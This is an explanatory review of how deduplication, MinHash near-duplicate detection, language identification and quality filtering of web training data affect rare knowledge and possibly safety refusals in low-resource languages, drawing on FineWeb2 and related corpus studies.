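# Effects of Deduplication and Data Pruning on Rare Knowledge and Safety Behavior in Low-Resource Languages

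## What are deduplication and data pruning, and why might they affect safety in small languages?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by predicting it, piece by piece, across an enormous collection of documents, most of them web pages. Developers collect far more than they use. Before training begins they remove repeated or nearly repeated documents, usually keeping one copy of each. This is deduplication. They also practice data pruning: a rule or a score marks certain documents as not worth training on, and those go too. (Engineers also speak of pruning when they delete weights, the numbers inside an already trained model. That is a separate technique.)

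The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, cites research in which chatbots behaved harmfully more often when the language was scarce in their training data, as many languages of the Global South are. The refusal gap is the difference between a model's refusal rates for equivalent harmful requests in languages with plentiful text and in languages with little. Deleting training data may contribute to this gap. If developers remove much of what a model could have learned about a small language, the model may fail to recognize that a request written in it is dangerous. This explanation involves several steps, and judging it requires some knowledge of how developers build a model.

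### From web page to chatbot

Most open training collections begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its October 2026 release holds 2.16 billion pages, and *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) puts the whole archive at around 250 billion as of late 2023. A crawler starts from a list of seed addresses and follows links outward, so it never archives a page that it can't reach through those links. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always been skewed towards English, and since October 2024 it has collected seed addresses in other languages. Thom Vaughan, an engineer there, counted 266 contributions from 67 people and more than 4,700 new addresses. That is a small number compared with two billion pages, though each address can lead to many more pages.

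The next steps differ between developers, many of whom publish little about them. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) described every step of a pipeline for more than a thousand languages and released its code. They took 96 Common Crawl snapshots, removed web pages whose addresses were on a blocklist of adult sites, and extracted the readable text from the rest.

The next step is language identification. A small, fast classifier uses the character sequences in a document to assign a language label and a confidence score. One common classifier has labels for 176 languages, and the one that Penedo and colleagues chose has labels for about 1,880. A document in a language without a label either disappears or enters the collection as some other language. The developer also discards documents that score below a chosen confidence threshold, so this step already prunes the data.

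Deduplication compares documents with one another without judging their quality. The simplest versions match web addresses or identical text, and others match meaning. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which documents a collection of European Portuguese web text, describes a method called MinHash as the standard at large scale. MinHash estimates how many short word sequences two documents share. The software groups heavily overlapping documents into a duplicate cluster, and the developer keeps one document from each cluster. Developers must decide how much overlap makes a document a duplicate and how widely to search for duplicates. Penedo and colleagues searched all their crawl snapshots together, language by language. Poolside, a company that builds coding models, instead searches within one snapshot at a time, according to its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), so a page that appears in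 several crawls can survive several times.

A quality filter scores each document separately. In the general form given by Albalak and colleagues, a utility function *v* assigns a number *v*(*x*) to each document *x*, and a selection rule keeps the document if, for example, *v*(*x*) exceeds a threshold *t* chosen by the developer. The function can be as simple as 1 for any document of more than ten tokens (words or pieces of words) and 0 for the rest. It can also be a trained classifier's estimate of how likely the text is to be a Wikipedia article, with *t* at 0.9. Because *v* depends only on *x* in both cases, the filter cannot take into account whether a page is the only one on its subject.

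Many filters apply simple rules about repeated words, average word length or the share of lines that end in punctuation. Sensible settings depend on the language, since German words, for example, have more characters than Chinese words. Learned filters pose a different problem because they must be trained. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes one set of these filters that covers 20 languages and another that covers 17. It argues that current methods either require existing good text in each language or have not been tested beyond high-resource languages.

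Some developers now rely more on ranking documents than on rejecting them. Poolside scores web samples, removes 25.8 percent of them, and draws on the rest according to score, so weaker documents appear in training less often. It deliberately keeps some middling and poor text "to preserve long-tail diversity". Developers also order the steps differently. Most deduplicate last because it takes so much computation, but Penedo and colleagues deduplicated before quality filtering to see how each filter affected the finished collection.

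Developers then pretrain the model on the surviving text. The model predicts each next token and adjusts its weights to reduce its errors. Each time it processes a text that states a fact, it gets one exposure to that fact. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes pretraining as the key stage at which models develop their core representations of knowledge. Pretraining produces a base model, which will continue almost any text, including a request for help with a crime.

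After pretraining, safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Developers give it example answers, reward the responses that human raters prefer and train it against known attacks. They assemble this material separately, so the web filters don't remove any of it. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) pointed out that most research on safety training had concentrated on English. A model that learns in English to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions must therefore apply the lesson in Swahili. This is called cross-lingual transfer, and it presumably depends on how well pretraining taught the model Swahili, so deleting Swahili text before pretraining could affect safety behavior that developers teach much later.

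### What developers gain by deleting

One reason developers discard data is to save computing time. The cost of training grows with the number of tokens, and Albalak and colleagues list lower bills and a smaller carbon footprint among the benefits of data selection. Another reason is that web text is full of menus, spam and gibberish. *Lost in Translation* (2023), a study of how language models handle text outside English, reports that web data is more often pornographic, nonsensical or not language at all in languages that have less of it. Keeping everything would give developers more text in those languages, but quite possibly a worse sample of it.

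Repeated text also encourages memorization, which is a model's ability to reproduce specific passages or facts from its training text, as opposed to general patterns. If a page with someone's home address appears on a thousand mirror sites, a model trained on all of them processes the address a thousand times and may repeat it to a stranger. *Fine PT-PT Web* cites earlier research showing that deduplication reduces memorization and tends to improve models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists fewer privacy and copyright violations and less harmful content among the benefits of data curation. Developers also remove test questions from training data, because a benchmark score means little if the model was trained on the answers.

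A model learns an obscure but useful fact the same way it memorizes a leaked address, through repeated exposure. MinHash measures how much texts overlap and doesn't account for whether the shared passage is worth remembering.

The benefit of deleting data also depends on how long a model is trained. Poolside trained its models on more than 30 trillion tokens, drawn from a pool of about 27 trillion unique ones, and its engineers argue that aggressive filtering suits shorter runs better. With the stricter pipeline behind their first model, they repeated the best material too often, so they loosened the filters for the next one.

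### Small languages and the long tail

A language's resource level usually means its share of Common Crawl. Deng and colleagues call a language high-resource if its share is above 1 percent, medium-resource if it is between 0.1 and 1 percent, and low-resource if it is below 0.1 percent. They mainly tested Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese (high), Arabic, Korean and Thai (medium), and Bengali, Swahili and Javanese (low).

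The tiers hide how sharply the amount of data falls from one language to the next. *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) lists languages' shares of a crawl from early 2025. Multiplying those shares by the size of the October 2026 crawl gives the following rough page counts.

| Language | Share of crawl | Pages in a crawl of 2.16 billion |
|---|---|---|
| English | 43.37% | 937 million |
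| Spanish | 4.64% | 100 million |
| French | 4.52% | 98 million |
| Arabic | 0.66% | 14 million |
| Hindi | 0.20% | 4.3 million |
| Yoruba | 0.0009% | 19,000 |

Hindi and Yoruba are one tier apart, but Hindi has more than two hundred times as many pages as Yoruba. These counts were made before any filtering. They also rely on an automatic detector that, as Vaughan notes, can identify 160 languages, so languages outside that list have no measured share.

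The cut-offs are conventions. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) notes that no universal definition exists, and applies the 0.1 percent line to a different quantity, the share of online content measured by a survey of websites. A language's category can also change over time. Deng and colleagues classify Bengali as low-resource, but Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), who apply the same thresholds to a crawl from November 2024 in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, classify it as medium-resource. "Small" refers to the amount of text in a language, so it can describe a language with many speakers, such as Bengali, which has about 285 million native speakers.

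*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes web text as approximately following a power law, in which a few facts and topics appear very often and most appear rarely. In the simplest such law, the item at rank *r* appears with frequency proportional to 1/*r*, so the ten-thousandth most common fact appears one ten-thousandth as often as the most common. The long tail is the many facts, topics and languages that are each rare in the data.

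Penedo and colleagues' finished collection has a long tail of languages with little text. Of its 1,868 language-script pairs, only 203 have at least 10,000 documents, and 642 have a hundred or fewer. In 70 percent of the pairs, more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia, so the text covers a narrow range of topics. A model could be trained on all the text in these pairs and see very little about drugs, weapons or fraud.

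Some knowledge is rare in English too. Badhe and colleagues count cultural, specialist and historical knowledge as rare, along with knowledge held in small languages, and these categories overlap. A Yoruba page on an uncommon local illness is rare because of both its language and its subject. Pages like that are an obvious place to check whether pruning does damage.

### The hypothesis in four claims

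The suspicion that deletion weakens safety in small languages combines four claims:

1. Deduplication and data pruning fall hardest on rare text.
2. Models lose rare knowledge as a result.
3. The loss of that knowledge weakens safety behavior.
4. The effect is largest in low-resource languages.

"Hardest" can mean that developers delete a larger fraction of rare text than of common text, or that deleting the same fraction does more harm. If developers halved the pages in the table, English would keep more than 400 million and Yoruba fewer than 10,000. The deletion rate would be the same, but a fact that had appeared on two Yoruba pages might then appear on one or none. A complete record of what the filters removed would show the deletion rates, but not how much harm the deletions did.

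Removing a large share of the data does not necessarily reduce what a model knows. The deleted pages may be spam, or copies whose content remains in a document the developer kept. A model may also learn a fact from text in another language and still be able to state it in Yoruba after the Yoruba page is removed. But the deleted copies may instead have provided the repetition the model needed to learn the fact. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing models trained with and without the deletion.

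The step from lost knowledge to weaker safety is the least obvious, and even its direction is uncertain. Missing knowledge can make a model safer, which is why some developers deliberately filter out virology papers that could help it assist with a biological weapon. For the hypothesis to hold, the missing knowledge must be something the model needs to recognize a harmful request, such as a slang word for a drug or the ordinary vocabulary of threats in that language. A model that lacks other knowledge, such as the names of local villages, can still refuse harmful requests.

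*The 2026 Singapore Consensus* cites evidence that curating pretraining data greatly affects both what a system can do and what it tends to do. This makes the third claim plausible, but the evidence is discussed in the context of deliberate curation for safety, not the accidental loss of rare text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that filtering appears to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviors. Refusal looks more like a behavior than a domain, which is another reason for caution about the claim.

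Even if lost knowledge does weaken refusals, pruning may not affect low-resource languages the most. Developers may set less strict pruning thresholds for them, or these languages may have so little text on the web that the scarcity itself does the damage and pruning hardly changes what a model learns. In either case, the largest effect might be on medium-resource languages, which have enough text for its removal to matter.

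A refusal gap between English and small languages is, by itself, weak evidence that deduplication or pruning affects safety. Safety training done mostly in English could produce the same gap even if nobody had pruned the data.

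## Does deduplication remove more from small languages?

Deduplication removes a document only when the collection holds something similar, so it keeps a page that is the only one on its subject, in any language. Small languages may still be vulnerable, because much of their text comes from a few sites, and programs wrote many of their Wikipedia articles by filling in a template. How much they lose depends on how the software identifies duplicates.

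### How the software finds duplicates

The simplest deduplication method is exact hashing. A hash function converts a text of any length into a short code, and identical texts get the same code. *EMMA-500* (2024), which documents a training collection in 939 languages, applies the MD5 hash function to each document and compares the codes to find repeats. Changing a single comma changes the code, so exact hashing misses the repeat when two websites publish the same news story under different headlines.

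MinHash can catch that story. The software first cuts each document into overlapping sequences of words, called n-grams. With five words to a sequence, "the ferry leaves at nine every morning" yields three of them. If *A* and *B* are the sets of n-grams in two documents, their similarity is the number they share divided by the number of different n-grams in the two together:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

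Comparing complete sets across billions of documents would take too long, so the software compresses each set into a signature. A hash function assigns a number to every n-gram, and the software records only the smallest number in each document. The numbers are effectively random, so every n-gram in the combined set of two documents is equally likely to have the smallest one. The documents record the same minimum if they share the n-gram that has it, which happens with probability *J*. Using *k* different hash functions gives a signature of *k* numbers. The share of positions at which two signatures agree estimates *J*, and *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a corpus of Somali web text, gives the standard error of this estimate as √(*J*(1 − *J*)/*k*). With 112 hash functions and a true similarity of 0.8, the standard error is about 0.04.

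Even signatures are too numerous to compare pair by pair, so Penedo and colleagues divided each signature of 112 numbers into 14 buckets of 8. Two documents match if all eight numbers agree in at least one bucket. If two documents have similarity *s*, a given bucket agrees with probability *s*⁸ and none of the 14 agrees with probability (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, so the documents match with probability 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴.

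| Similarity *s* | Chance of a match |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.6 | 21% |
| 0.7 | 56% |
| 0.8 | 92% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% |

The software then joins matching documents into clusters. If document A matches B and B matches C, all three usually end up in the same cluster, even when A and C have little in common. Some developers add a similarity check. The Somali pipeline, for example, uses buckets only to find candidate pairs, then calculates each pair's exact similarity and requires at least 0.8.

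When two texts differ by one word, the software is more likely to treat them as duplicates if they are long. Changing one word in the middle of a text alters five of its five-word sequences. Two versions of a 100-word article would then share 91 of their 101 distinct sequences, a similarity of 0.90, and the software would almost certainly treat them as duplicates. Two versions of a 20-word notice would share only 11 of 21, and the chance of a match would be about 8 percent. Two long pages that differ only in the name of a drug or the number of people killed therefore count as copies, and one of those facts is lost when the software removes a page.

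The method also depends on what counts as a word. Thai script doesn't put spaces between words. If software split Thai text only at spaces, a single "word" could be a whole phrase, so one small edit would change most of the sequences and near-copies would be missed. If it split the text into single characters, unrelated documents would be mistaken for copies because they share many runs of five characters. Penedo and colleagues collected word-splitting programs for Thai, Khmer, Lao, Tibetan, Burmese and other languages. For languages without one, they used the program for a related language, so the Italian program also splits Neapolitan and Sicilian. Even when words are split well, five-word sequences hold different amounts of content in different languages. *Corpora Deduplication or Duplication in Natural Language Processing of Few Resourced Languages?* (Guzmán-Landa, Torres-Moreno and colleagues,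 2026) reports that one word in Nahuatl, an indigenous language of Mexico, can carry what other languages express in five or six. A run of five Nahuatl words therefore covers much more content than a run of five English ones, so a small edit to a Nahuatl text lowers the measured similarity more.

In Armenian, deduplication gave similar results whether it compared sequences of words or of characters. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) describes a corpus of 5.82 million Armenian documents and compares two deduplication programs, both using 14 buckets of 8 hashes. The program that used five-word sequences flagged 22.4 percent of documents for removal, and the one that used 30-character sequences flagged 23.5 percent. On a sample of 100,000 documents, they made the same decision 99.2 percent of the time. This is reassuring for other languages that put spaces between words, but it is little evidence about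 languages that don't, such as Khmer.

### How much text each language loses

Penedo and colleagues do not report what share of each language deduplication removed, but they recorded the original cluster size on every document they kept and released the collection as it stood before quality filtering. Anyone can therefore calculate each language's removal rate as 1 minus the ratio of kept documents to the sum of their cluster sizes. Comparing these rates across more than a thousand languages would answer the question for this pipeline.

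Published deduplication rates come from separate projects. *CulturaX* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) combined two large web collections in 167 languages and used MinHash to reduce the total from 8,309 million documents to 7,521 million. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (Alrashed and Orabona, 2025) merged several existing web collections for each of three languages before deduplicating. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a corpus of Polish works from before 1918.

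| Text | Removed as near-duplicates |
|---|---|
| Web text in 167 languages (Nguyen and colleagues) | 9.5% of documents |
| Somali web text (*SomaliWeb v1*) | 10.6% of documents |
| Armenian corpus (*From Zero to Hero*) | 22.4% of documents |
| Arabic, merged collections (Alrashed and Orabona) | 40.9% of tokens |
| Hindi, merged collections (Alrashed and Orabona) | 41.5% of tokens |
| Turkish, merged collections (Alrashed and Orabona) | 45.4% of tokens |
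| Polish before 1918 (*Wieszcz-XIX*) | 0.2% of bytes |

The rates in this list don't suggest that small languages lose more, but they reflect how each project gathered its text at least as much as the language. Alrashed and Orabona merged collections that had crawled many of the same pages. Exact copies had already been removed from one of the two collections behind CulturaX. The Polish corpus consists largely of library scans, in which the typical duplicate is a book that someone uploaded three times. Its low rate also reflects a limit of MinHash. A short text contained entirely in a long one has a low *J*, because the long text contributes many other sequences. When the Polish project tested a sample of 2,944 documents for this kind of overlap, about 6 percent were at least half contained in another document.

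Deduplication rates can be far higher for shorter units of text. In the English–Irish part of *A New Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies* (2024), deduplication reduced 15.6 million cleaned pairs of translated segments to just under 1 million, a loss of 94 percent. Because these segments are short, this rate can't be compared with the rates for whole pages.

Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) made a fairer comparison in *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* by applying the same software to the same kind of text, the non-English editions of Wikipedia. Exact matching removed only 1 percent of articles overall, but almost 60 percent of the 33,819 in Yoruba, many of which consisted of a single word meaning "reference". MinHash, with a similarity threshold of 0.85, then flagged 28 percent of all articles. The rate was 80 percent in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines,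 58 percent in Vietnamese, 47 percent in Swedish, 35 percent in Dutch and 15 percent in Arabic.

Swedish and Dutch are not small languages. Bots, programs that generate articles automatically, wrote most of the text in the Wikipedia editions that lost the most. Tatariya and colleagues sorted the editions into four tiers by how much text survived all their cleaning, including a step that removed foreign scripts. The tiers only weakly matched how well resourced the languages were. Of the languages in the two lowest resource categories, 113 have editions in the tier that lost least, while others, such as Yoruba and Twi, are near the bottom. Small Wikipedias that people wrote by hand keep nearly everything, but those full of templates lose much of their text, whether they are small or large.

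### When near-copies contain different facts

Most of the deleted Yoruba articles contained nothing to learn, but other templated articles do contain facts. In Pangasinan, another language of the Philippines, MinHash grouped articles about the country's regions because they repeat the same sentences with different names and numbers. One lists the population of Central Visayas as 6,640,875, and another lists that of the Ilocos Region as 5,342,453. If the software keeps only one of these articles, the other population figure may disappear from the Pangasinan data.

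Whether this happens depends on the settings. If the two passages are split at spaces into five-word sequences, they share only about a third of those sequences, because each changed name or number alters every sequence that contains it. Penedo and colleagues used 14 buckets of 8 hashes, which is very unlikely to produce a match at that similarity, so their setting would probably have kept both articles. Longer template pages, with more fixed text around each number, would still be at risk of removal.

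Deleting only the repeated passage instead of the whole document would avoid the problem. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) argues for this and for treating passages differently based on how often they recur. Text that recurs very often is likely to be a page template, while text that recurs a few times may be a quotation or an updated version and may still be useful.

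Templates matter most where Wikipedia makes up much of the available text. Penedo and colleagues report that 70 percent of their corpora come mainly from Bible and Wikipedia sites. Most of that material is Bible text, and they list about 40 sites that publish it. When several sites carry the same translation, deduplication leaves one copy, so the model loses repetition but no content. Two different translations of a chapter share few five-word sequences, so both stay. In the Wikipedia portion, as in the Pangasinan example, a deleted near-copy may have been the only text in the language that stated a particular fact. The 70 percent figure describes the corpora after deduplication, so repeated pages alone don't explain these languages' dependence on a few sources.

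### How removal changes what the model reads

Developers usually decide in advance how many tokens to train on, so deleting copies leaves more of those tokens for the remaining text, including text that was never duplicated.

If a developer trains on *T* tokens drawn evenly from a corpus of *N* tokens, a text with *c* copies in the corpus appears about *cT*/*N* times in training. If deduplication keeps a fraction *q* of the copies and a fraction *r* of the corpus, and the developer still trains on *T* tokens, the text appears about *qcT*/(*rN*) times. The number of exposures therefore changes by a factor of *q*/*r*.

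If deduplication keeps a fraction *r* of a corpus's tokens and the training budget stays the same, the model trains on a unique text 1/*r* times as often. A text whose *c* copies are cut to one gains exposures only if *c* is smaller than 1/*r*. For example, suppose a corpus shrinks from 100 million tokens to 60 million and the training budget is 300 million tokens. The model then makes five passes over the corpus instead of three, so exposures to a unique text rise from three to five. For a text cut from two copies to one, exposures fall from six to five.

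| Copies before | Exposures before | Exposures after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 10 | 30 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 5 |

The spam page with a thousand copies loses the most exposures, as the developer intended. But a useful article that appears on two sites also loses exposures unless deduplication removes more than half the corpus. An article on ten sites falls from 30 exposures to 5. If a model needs 20 exposures to learn a fact, deduplication is most likely to hurt this moderately repeated text, while the rarest text gains exposures.

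The same calculation works for facts, with some care. If two pages state a fact in different words, the software keeps both, and the model's exposures to the fact rise from 6 to 10. If the fact appears only on a template page that the software deletes, *q* is zero. Unique text gains nothing if the developer trains for a fixed number of passes over the data, because the budget then shrinks with the corpus. Unique text stays at 3 exposures, and text with two copies falls from 6 to 3.

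The fraction *r* counts tokens, not documents, which makes a large difference for template pages. MinHash flagged 28 percent of non-English Wikipedia articles, but those articles held only 8 percent of the characters. Removing them would raise the exposures of the remaining text by about 9 percent.

In a multilingual model, the outcome depends on how the developer mixes languages. If the developer samples from one pool in proportion to each language's size, *r* refers to the whole pool. Suppose the pool keeps 60 percent of its tokens. A small language that keeps 90 percent then ends up with 1.5 times its former share of training, while one that keeps 40 percent loses a third of its share.

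Many developers instead give each language a fixed sampling weight. Then *r* refers to that language alone, and the language's share of training stays the same however much deduplication removes. The model sees the remaining text more often. If a language keeps 40 percent of its tokens, the model sees a unique page 10 times instead of 4.

Those extra passes may not help much. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026), which uses Arabic as a stand-in for a language with little text, cites earlier research showing that repetition beyond a threshold harms a model, because the model uses its capacity to memorize text and generalizes less well. The threshold varies with the material. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares repeated with fresh text while holding each domain's share of training constant. Going from one pass to four did little harm with mathematics, but results worsened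 sharply beyond two passes with Wikipedia text. If Wikipedia articles in small languages behave the same way, fixed weights would protect the language's share of training, but the model would learn less and less from the repeated text.

Removing duplicates can help a lot when they are mostly junk, because it makes room for other data. Fernando, Ranathunga and de Silva (2025), in *Improving the quality of Web-mined Parallel Corpora of Low-Resource Languages*, trained translation systems for English, Sinhala and Tamil on the 100,000 sentence pairs that a scoring model ranked best. Some scoring models had favored short pairs full of numbers and web addresses. Removing duplicates before choosing the 100,000 made room for other pairs. The largest gain was 18.6 points with one scoring model and 2.9 with another, on a scale that measures overlap with a reference translation. Sinhala is a low-resource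 language, so scarcity alone is not a reason to keep every copy.

### What happened when Penedo and colleagues trained models

Penedo and colleagues tested deduplication in nine languages: Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Turkish. They trained a separate 1.46-billion-parameter model for each language and each version of the data, so that text in one language couldn't influence results in another. In the deduplication test, every model trained on 350 billion tokens. They averaged scores on tests of reading, general knowledge, language understanding and common sense, adjusted so that guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100.

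Deduplication generally helped, but the effect varied considerably between languages, and the researchers saw no relation to resource level. They report detailed scores for six of the nine languages.

| Language | Resource level | Before deduplication | After deduplication | After quality filtering | After rehydration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | High | 20.3 | 20.9 | 22.5 | 24.3 |
| French | High | 18.3 | 18.0 | 21.9 | 23.6 |
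| Russian | High | 18.6 | 20.1 | 22.3 | 23.4 |
| Arabic | Medium | 21.7 | 22.1 | 24.2 | 25.2 |
| Thai | Medium | 11.1 | 11.0 | 11.9 | 13.1 |
| Turkish | Medium | 18.2 | 19.3 | 20.7 | 22.1 |

Russian and Turkish scores rose by more than a point with deduplication, while French and Thai scores fell by a few tenths, which could easily be chance. The detailed scores omit Hindi and the two low-resource languages, Swahili and Telugu, so they are a weak test of whether small languages respond differently. Each model was also trained on only one language, so the results don't show the effects of a multilingual mixture, where a change in one language's data can alter another's share.

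The last column refers to a step that Penedo and colleagues call rehydration. After keeping one document per cluster, they repeated some documents according to how many copies had originally existed. Tang and colleagues had earlier repeated the most-copied documents most, up to ten times for those with more than a thousand duplicates. Penedo and colleagues found that such heavily copied documents tend to be low quality, and looked for a better rule.

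They grouped documents by cluster size and checked what share of each group their quality filters removed. For French, the removal rate was U-shaped: it was above average for documents with no copies or very many, and lowest for those with a moderate number. Most of the other languages they checked had the same curve, but its position shifted with corpus size. The researchers then repeated documents ten times if they came from the cluster size with the lowest removal rate, included them only once if their group's rate was above average, and interpolated for the rest.

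A plausible explanation for the U-shape is that people copy useful articles to a few other sites, while spam and boilerplate either spread everywhere or vary enough to look unique. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues), an earlier paper on English web text, argued on similar grounds against removing every duplicate across all crawls. Deduplication gives unique text the 1/*r* gain in weight calculated above, even when that text is close to random noise.

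For rare knowledge, though, rehydration reverses the advantage. A unique page has a weight of 1. If the average weight across the corpus is 3, the page gets a third of the exposures it would get from deduplication alone. In the earlier example, its exposures would drop from 5 to about 1.7, below the 3 it had before deduplication. Test scores still rose because training on good common text improves results on general benchmarks, and losing an obscure fact would barely affect them.

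Small languages may also gain less from rehydration. The documentation for *FineWeb 2* reports clear improvements from it in some languages, "particularly high resource ones".

### Keeping or adding copies on purpose

If repeated text helps a model learn, a language with very little text might benefit from more copies. Guzmán-Landa and colleagues tested this with Nahuatl by copying a corpus of 6.6 million words up to 30 times, reaching 198 million words. They trained static word embeddings on each version, which represent each word's meaning with the same list of numbers wherever the word occurs. For each of 30 reference sentences, they used each model to rank five candidate sentences by similarity to it. They then scored how well these rankings agreed with those of native speakers, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

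The best method, FastText, improved from 0.459 to 0.495 with ten copies. Word2Vec improved more, from 0.357 to 0.483 with 22 copies, but still scored below FastText, and GloVe hardly changed. The scores are averages of five runs, and the improved scores are for whichever number of copies worked best. The test is also small.

The experiment also doesn't directly test deduplication, which changes each text's share of the corpus. Copying an entire corpus keeps those shares the same, much like training for longer on the original. A test of whether removing copies hurts Nahuatl would need to compare a corpus containing its natural duplicates with a deduplicated one, on the same training budget. It would also need to use language models, since static embeddings can't state facts or refuse requests.

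Alrashed and Orabona instead used duplicates as a sign of quality. They reasoned that a document is probably good if two research groups, each with its own filters, kept it in their Arabic web collections. They merged seven such collections and found near-duplicates with MinHash, using runs of five characters instead of five words. They also made a "matched" version containing only documents that at least two collections had kept. It held 54 billion tokens, compared with 178 billion in the full deduplicated set.

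A model trained on the matched Arabic text scored 0.161, compared with 0.153 for the full set and 0.154 for the best single collection, ArabicWeb24. In Turkish, the matched text barely beat the full set (0.204 against 0.203), and in Hindi it did slightly worse (0.087 against 0.089). The votes are also not fully independent. Nguyen and colleagues built CulturaX partly from the multilingual version of C4, but Alrashed and Orabona count C4 and CulturaX as separate sources. A document that appears in both may have been selected by one group and inherited by the other.

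ArabicWeb24 was the best single source, even though it shared little with the other six collections: nearly 94 percent of its documents survived deduplication against them. Removing the documents found only in ArabicWeb24 from the full mixture lowered the score from 0.153 to 0.144. The researchers conclude that a document's presence in several collections is good evidence of quality, but that its absence from the others is not evidence of poor quality.

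Penedo and colleagues released data for 1,868 language-script pairs, while CulturaX covers 167 languages and the multilingual C4 covers about a hundred. Most of those pairs have few other collections to compare against. A developer who required confirmation from a second collection could delete a small language's entire corpus, even if every page in it was good.

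## Which texts do language identification and quality filters discard?

Language-identification software sorts pages by language before any quality filter is applied. Yoruba pages that it labels as another language never reach the Yoruba data, while English pages that it labels as Yoruba become part of the model's Yoruba training. Pages wrongly labelled as a rare language can outnumber the genuine ones even when the software's error rate is very low.

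### Why small corpora fill up with other languages

Recall is the share of a language's pages that the classifier finds. The false positive rate is the share of all other pages to which it wrongly gives that language's label. Precision is the share of pages with the label that really are in the language. Penedo and colleagues give this formula for precision on a web crawl, where *x* is the language's true share of the crawl:

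precision = (*x* · recall) / (*x* · recall + (1 − *x*) · false positive rate)

Yoruba accounts for about 19,000 pages in a crawl of 2.16 billion. If a classifier finds 95 percent of them, or about 18,000, and wrongly labels 0.006 percent of all other pages as Yoruba, or about 130,000, then only about 12 percent of the resulting 148,000 "Yoruba" pages would be in Yoruba. That error rate is realistic. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) reports it as the average across 1,351 languages for GlotLID, the classifier that Penedo and colleagues used.

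The same classifier would probably show perfect precision on a balanced test of 1,000 Yoruba pages and 1,000 others, because it would label 950 of the Yoruba pages correctly and probably make no false positives. With the same error rates, its precision on web data would be 97 percent for Hindi, which is far more common online. To reach even 90 percent for Yoruba, it could mislabel no more than about one in a million non-Yoruba pages as Yoruba.

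Actual false positive rates differ between languages. A language with its own script may have few pages wrongly assigned to it, while a close relative of a large language may have many. Web text is also harder to classify than most test text. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues ran eight classifiers on 373,230 lines of web text in 109 languages, labelled by more than eighty volunteers, many of them language researchers. They scored each classifier by F1, which combines precision and recall into a number with a maximum of 100. GlotLID scored 96.5 on clean, professionally translated sentences in the languages it covers, but 68.6 on the web text.

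The two tests include different languages, and some of the errors on web text may be disagreements over labels, such as "Arabic" against "Egyptian Arabic". The researchers used existing classifiers, including GlotLID, to find web text for the volunteers to label. The web test therefore omits pages that no classifier recognizes, which makes it too easy in that respect.

Language identification may discard everyday writing, including slang and threats, before any quality filter runs. For most small languages, classifiers are trained mainly on religious texts because little other clean text exists, so they may recognize a sermon but miss a forum post in the same language. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues cite evidence that GlotLID tends to pick out religious pages from mixed web text. This tendency may be one reason why Bible sites supply so much of the text in small corpora. How much everyday writing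 is lost this way is unknown.

Larger models are not an obvious replacement. GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced, scored 70 on a sample covering the 1,351 languages, while GlotLID scored 90. GlotLID had an advantage, since the sample included Bible text and GlotLID had learned many of the languages from the Bible. But a large model would also cost far more to run on billions of pages.

### When deleting most of a corpus helps

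After inspecting their data for small languages, Penedo and colleagues added a filter to remove mislabelled pages. For each language, they compiled a list of distinctive words, which had more than 85% of their occurrences in that language (an "affinity" above 0.85). They treated a document as contamination if it contained none of its language's listed words.

By this measure, most of about 1,900 languages had very little contamination. Roughly a third had more than 10 percent, and some corpora were more than 90 percent mislabelled text. These software estimates can err in both directions. A document passes if it contains a single listed word, so the filter can miss mislabelled text. It can also remove genuine pages, as it did for Nigerian Pidgin, which shares so much vocabulary with English that its word list was short. The researchers restored documents whose web addresses contained terms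 such as "naija" or ".ng".

They also asked native speakers to check 2,000 documents each in Bavarian, Moroccan Arabic and Gilaki, which is spoken in northern Iran. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they published.

| Language | Genuine documents among 2,000 | Documents kept by the filter | Genuine documents kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilaki | 42 | 147 | 40 |
| Bavarian | 1,389 | 1,431 | 1,358 |
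| Moroccan Arabic | 35 | 749 | 31 |

The filter deleted 93 percent of the documents labeled Gilaki, but only two of the 1,853 it deleted were in Gilaki. The removal rate alone therefore greatly overstates how much Gilaki text was lost. The filter worked badly for Moroccan Arabic. It deleted four of the 35 genuine documents, and 96 percent of what it kept was in another language or variety. The researchers blame the classifier's training data, which represents Moroccan Arabic poorly.

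Confidence thresholds can also remove mislabelled text. Penedo and colleagues trained a series of models on Swahili text, raising the threshold each time so that less of the original data remained, and did the same for other languages. They scored the models on the same scale as in their deduplication tests.

| Share of labelled text removed | Swahili score | Hindi score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.8 | 9.7 |
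| 5% | 9.7 | 9.8 |
| 10% | 8.7 | 9.8 |
| 20% | 8.8 | 9.3 |
| 30% | 9.2 | 9.7 |
| 50% | 10.9 | 8.7 |
| 64% | 10.9 | not tested |
| 70% | 11.6 | not tested |

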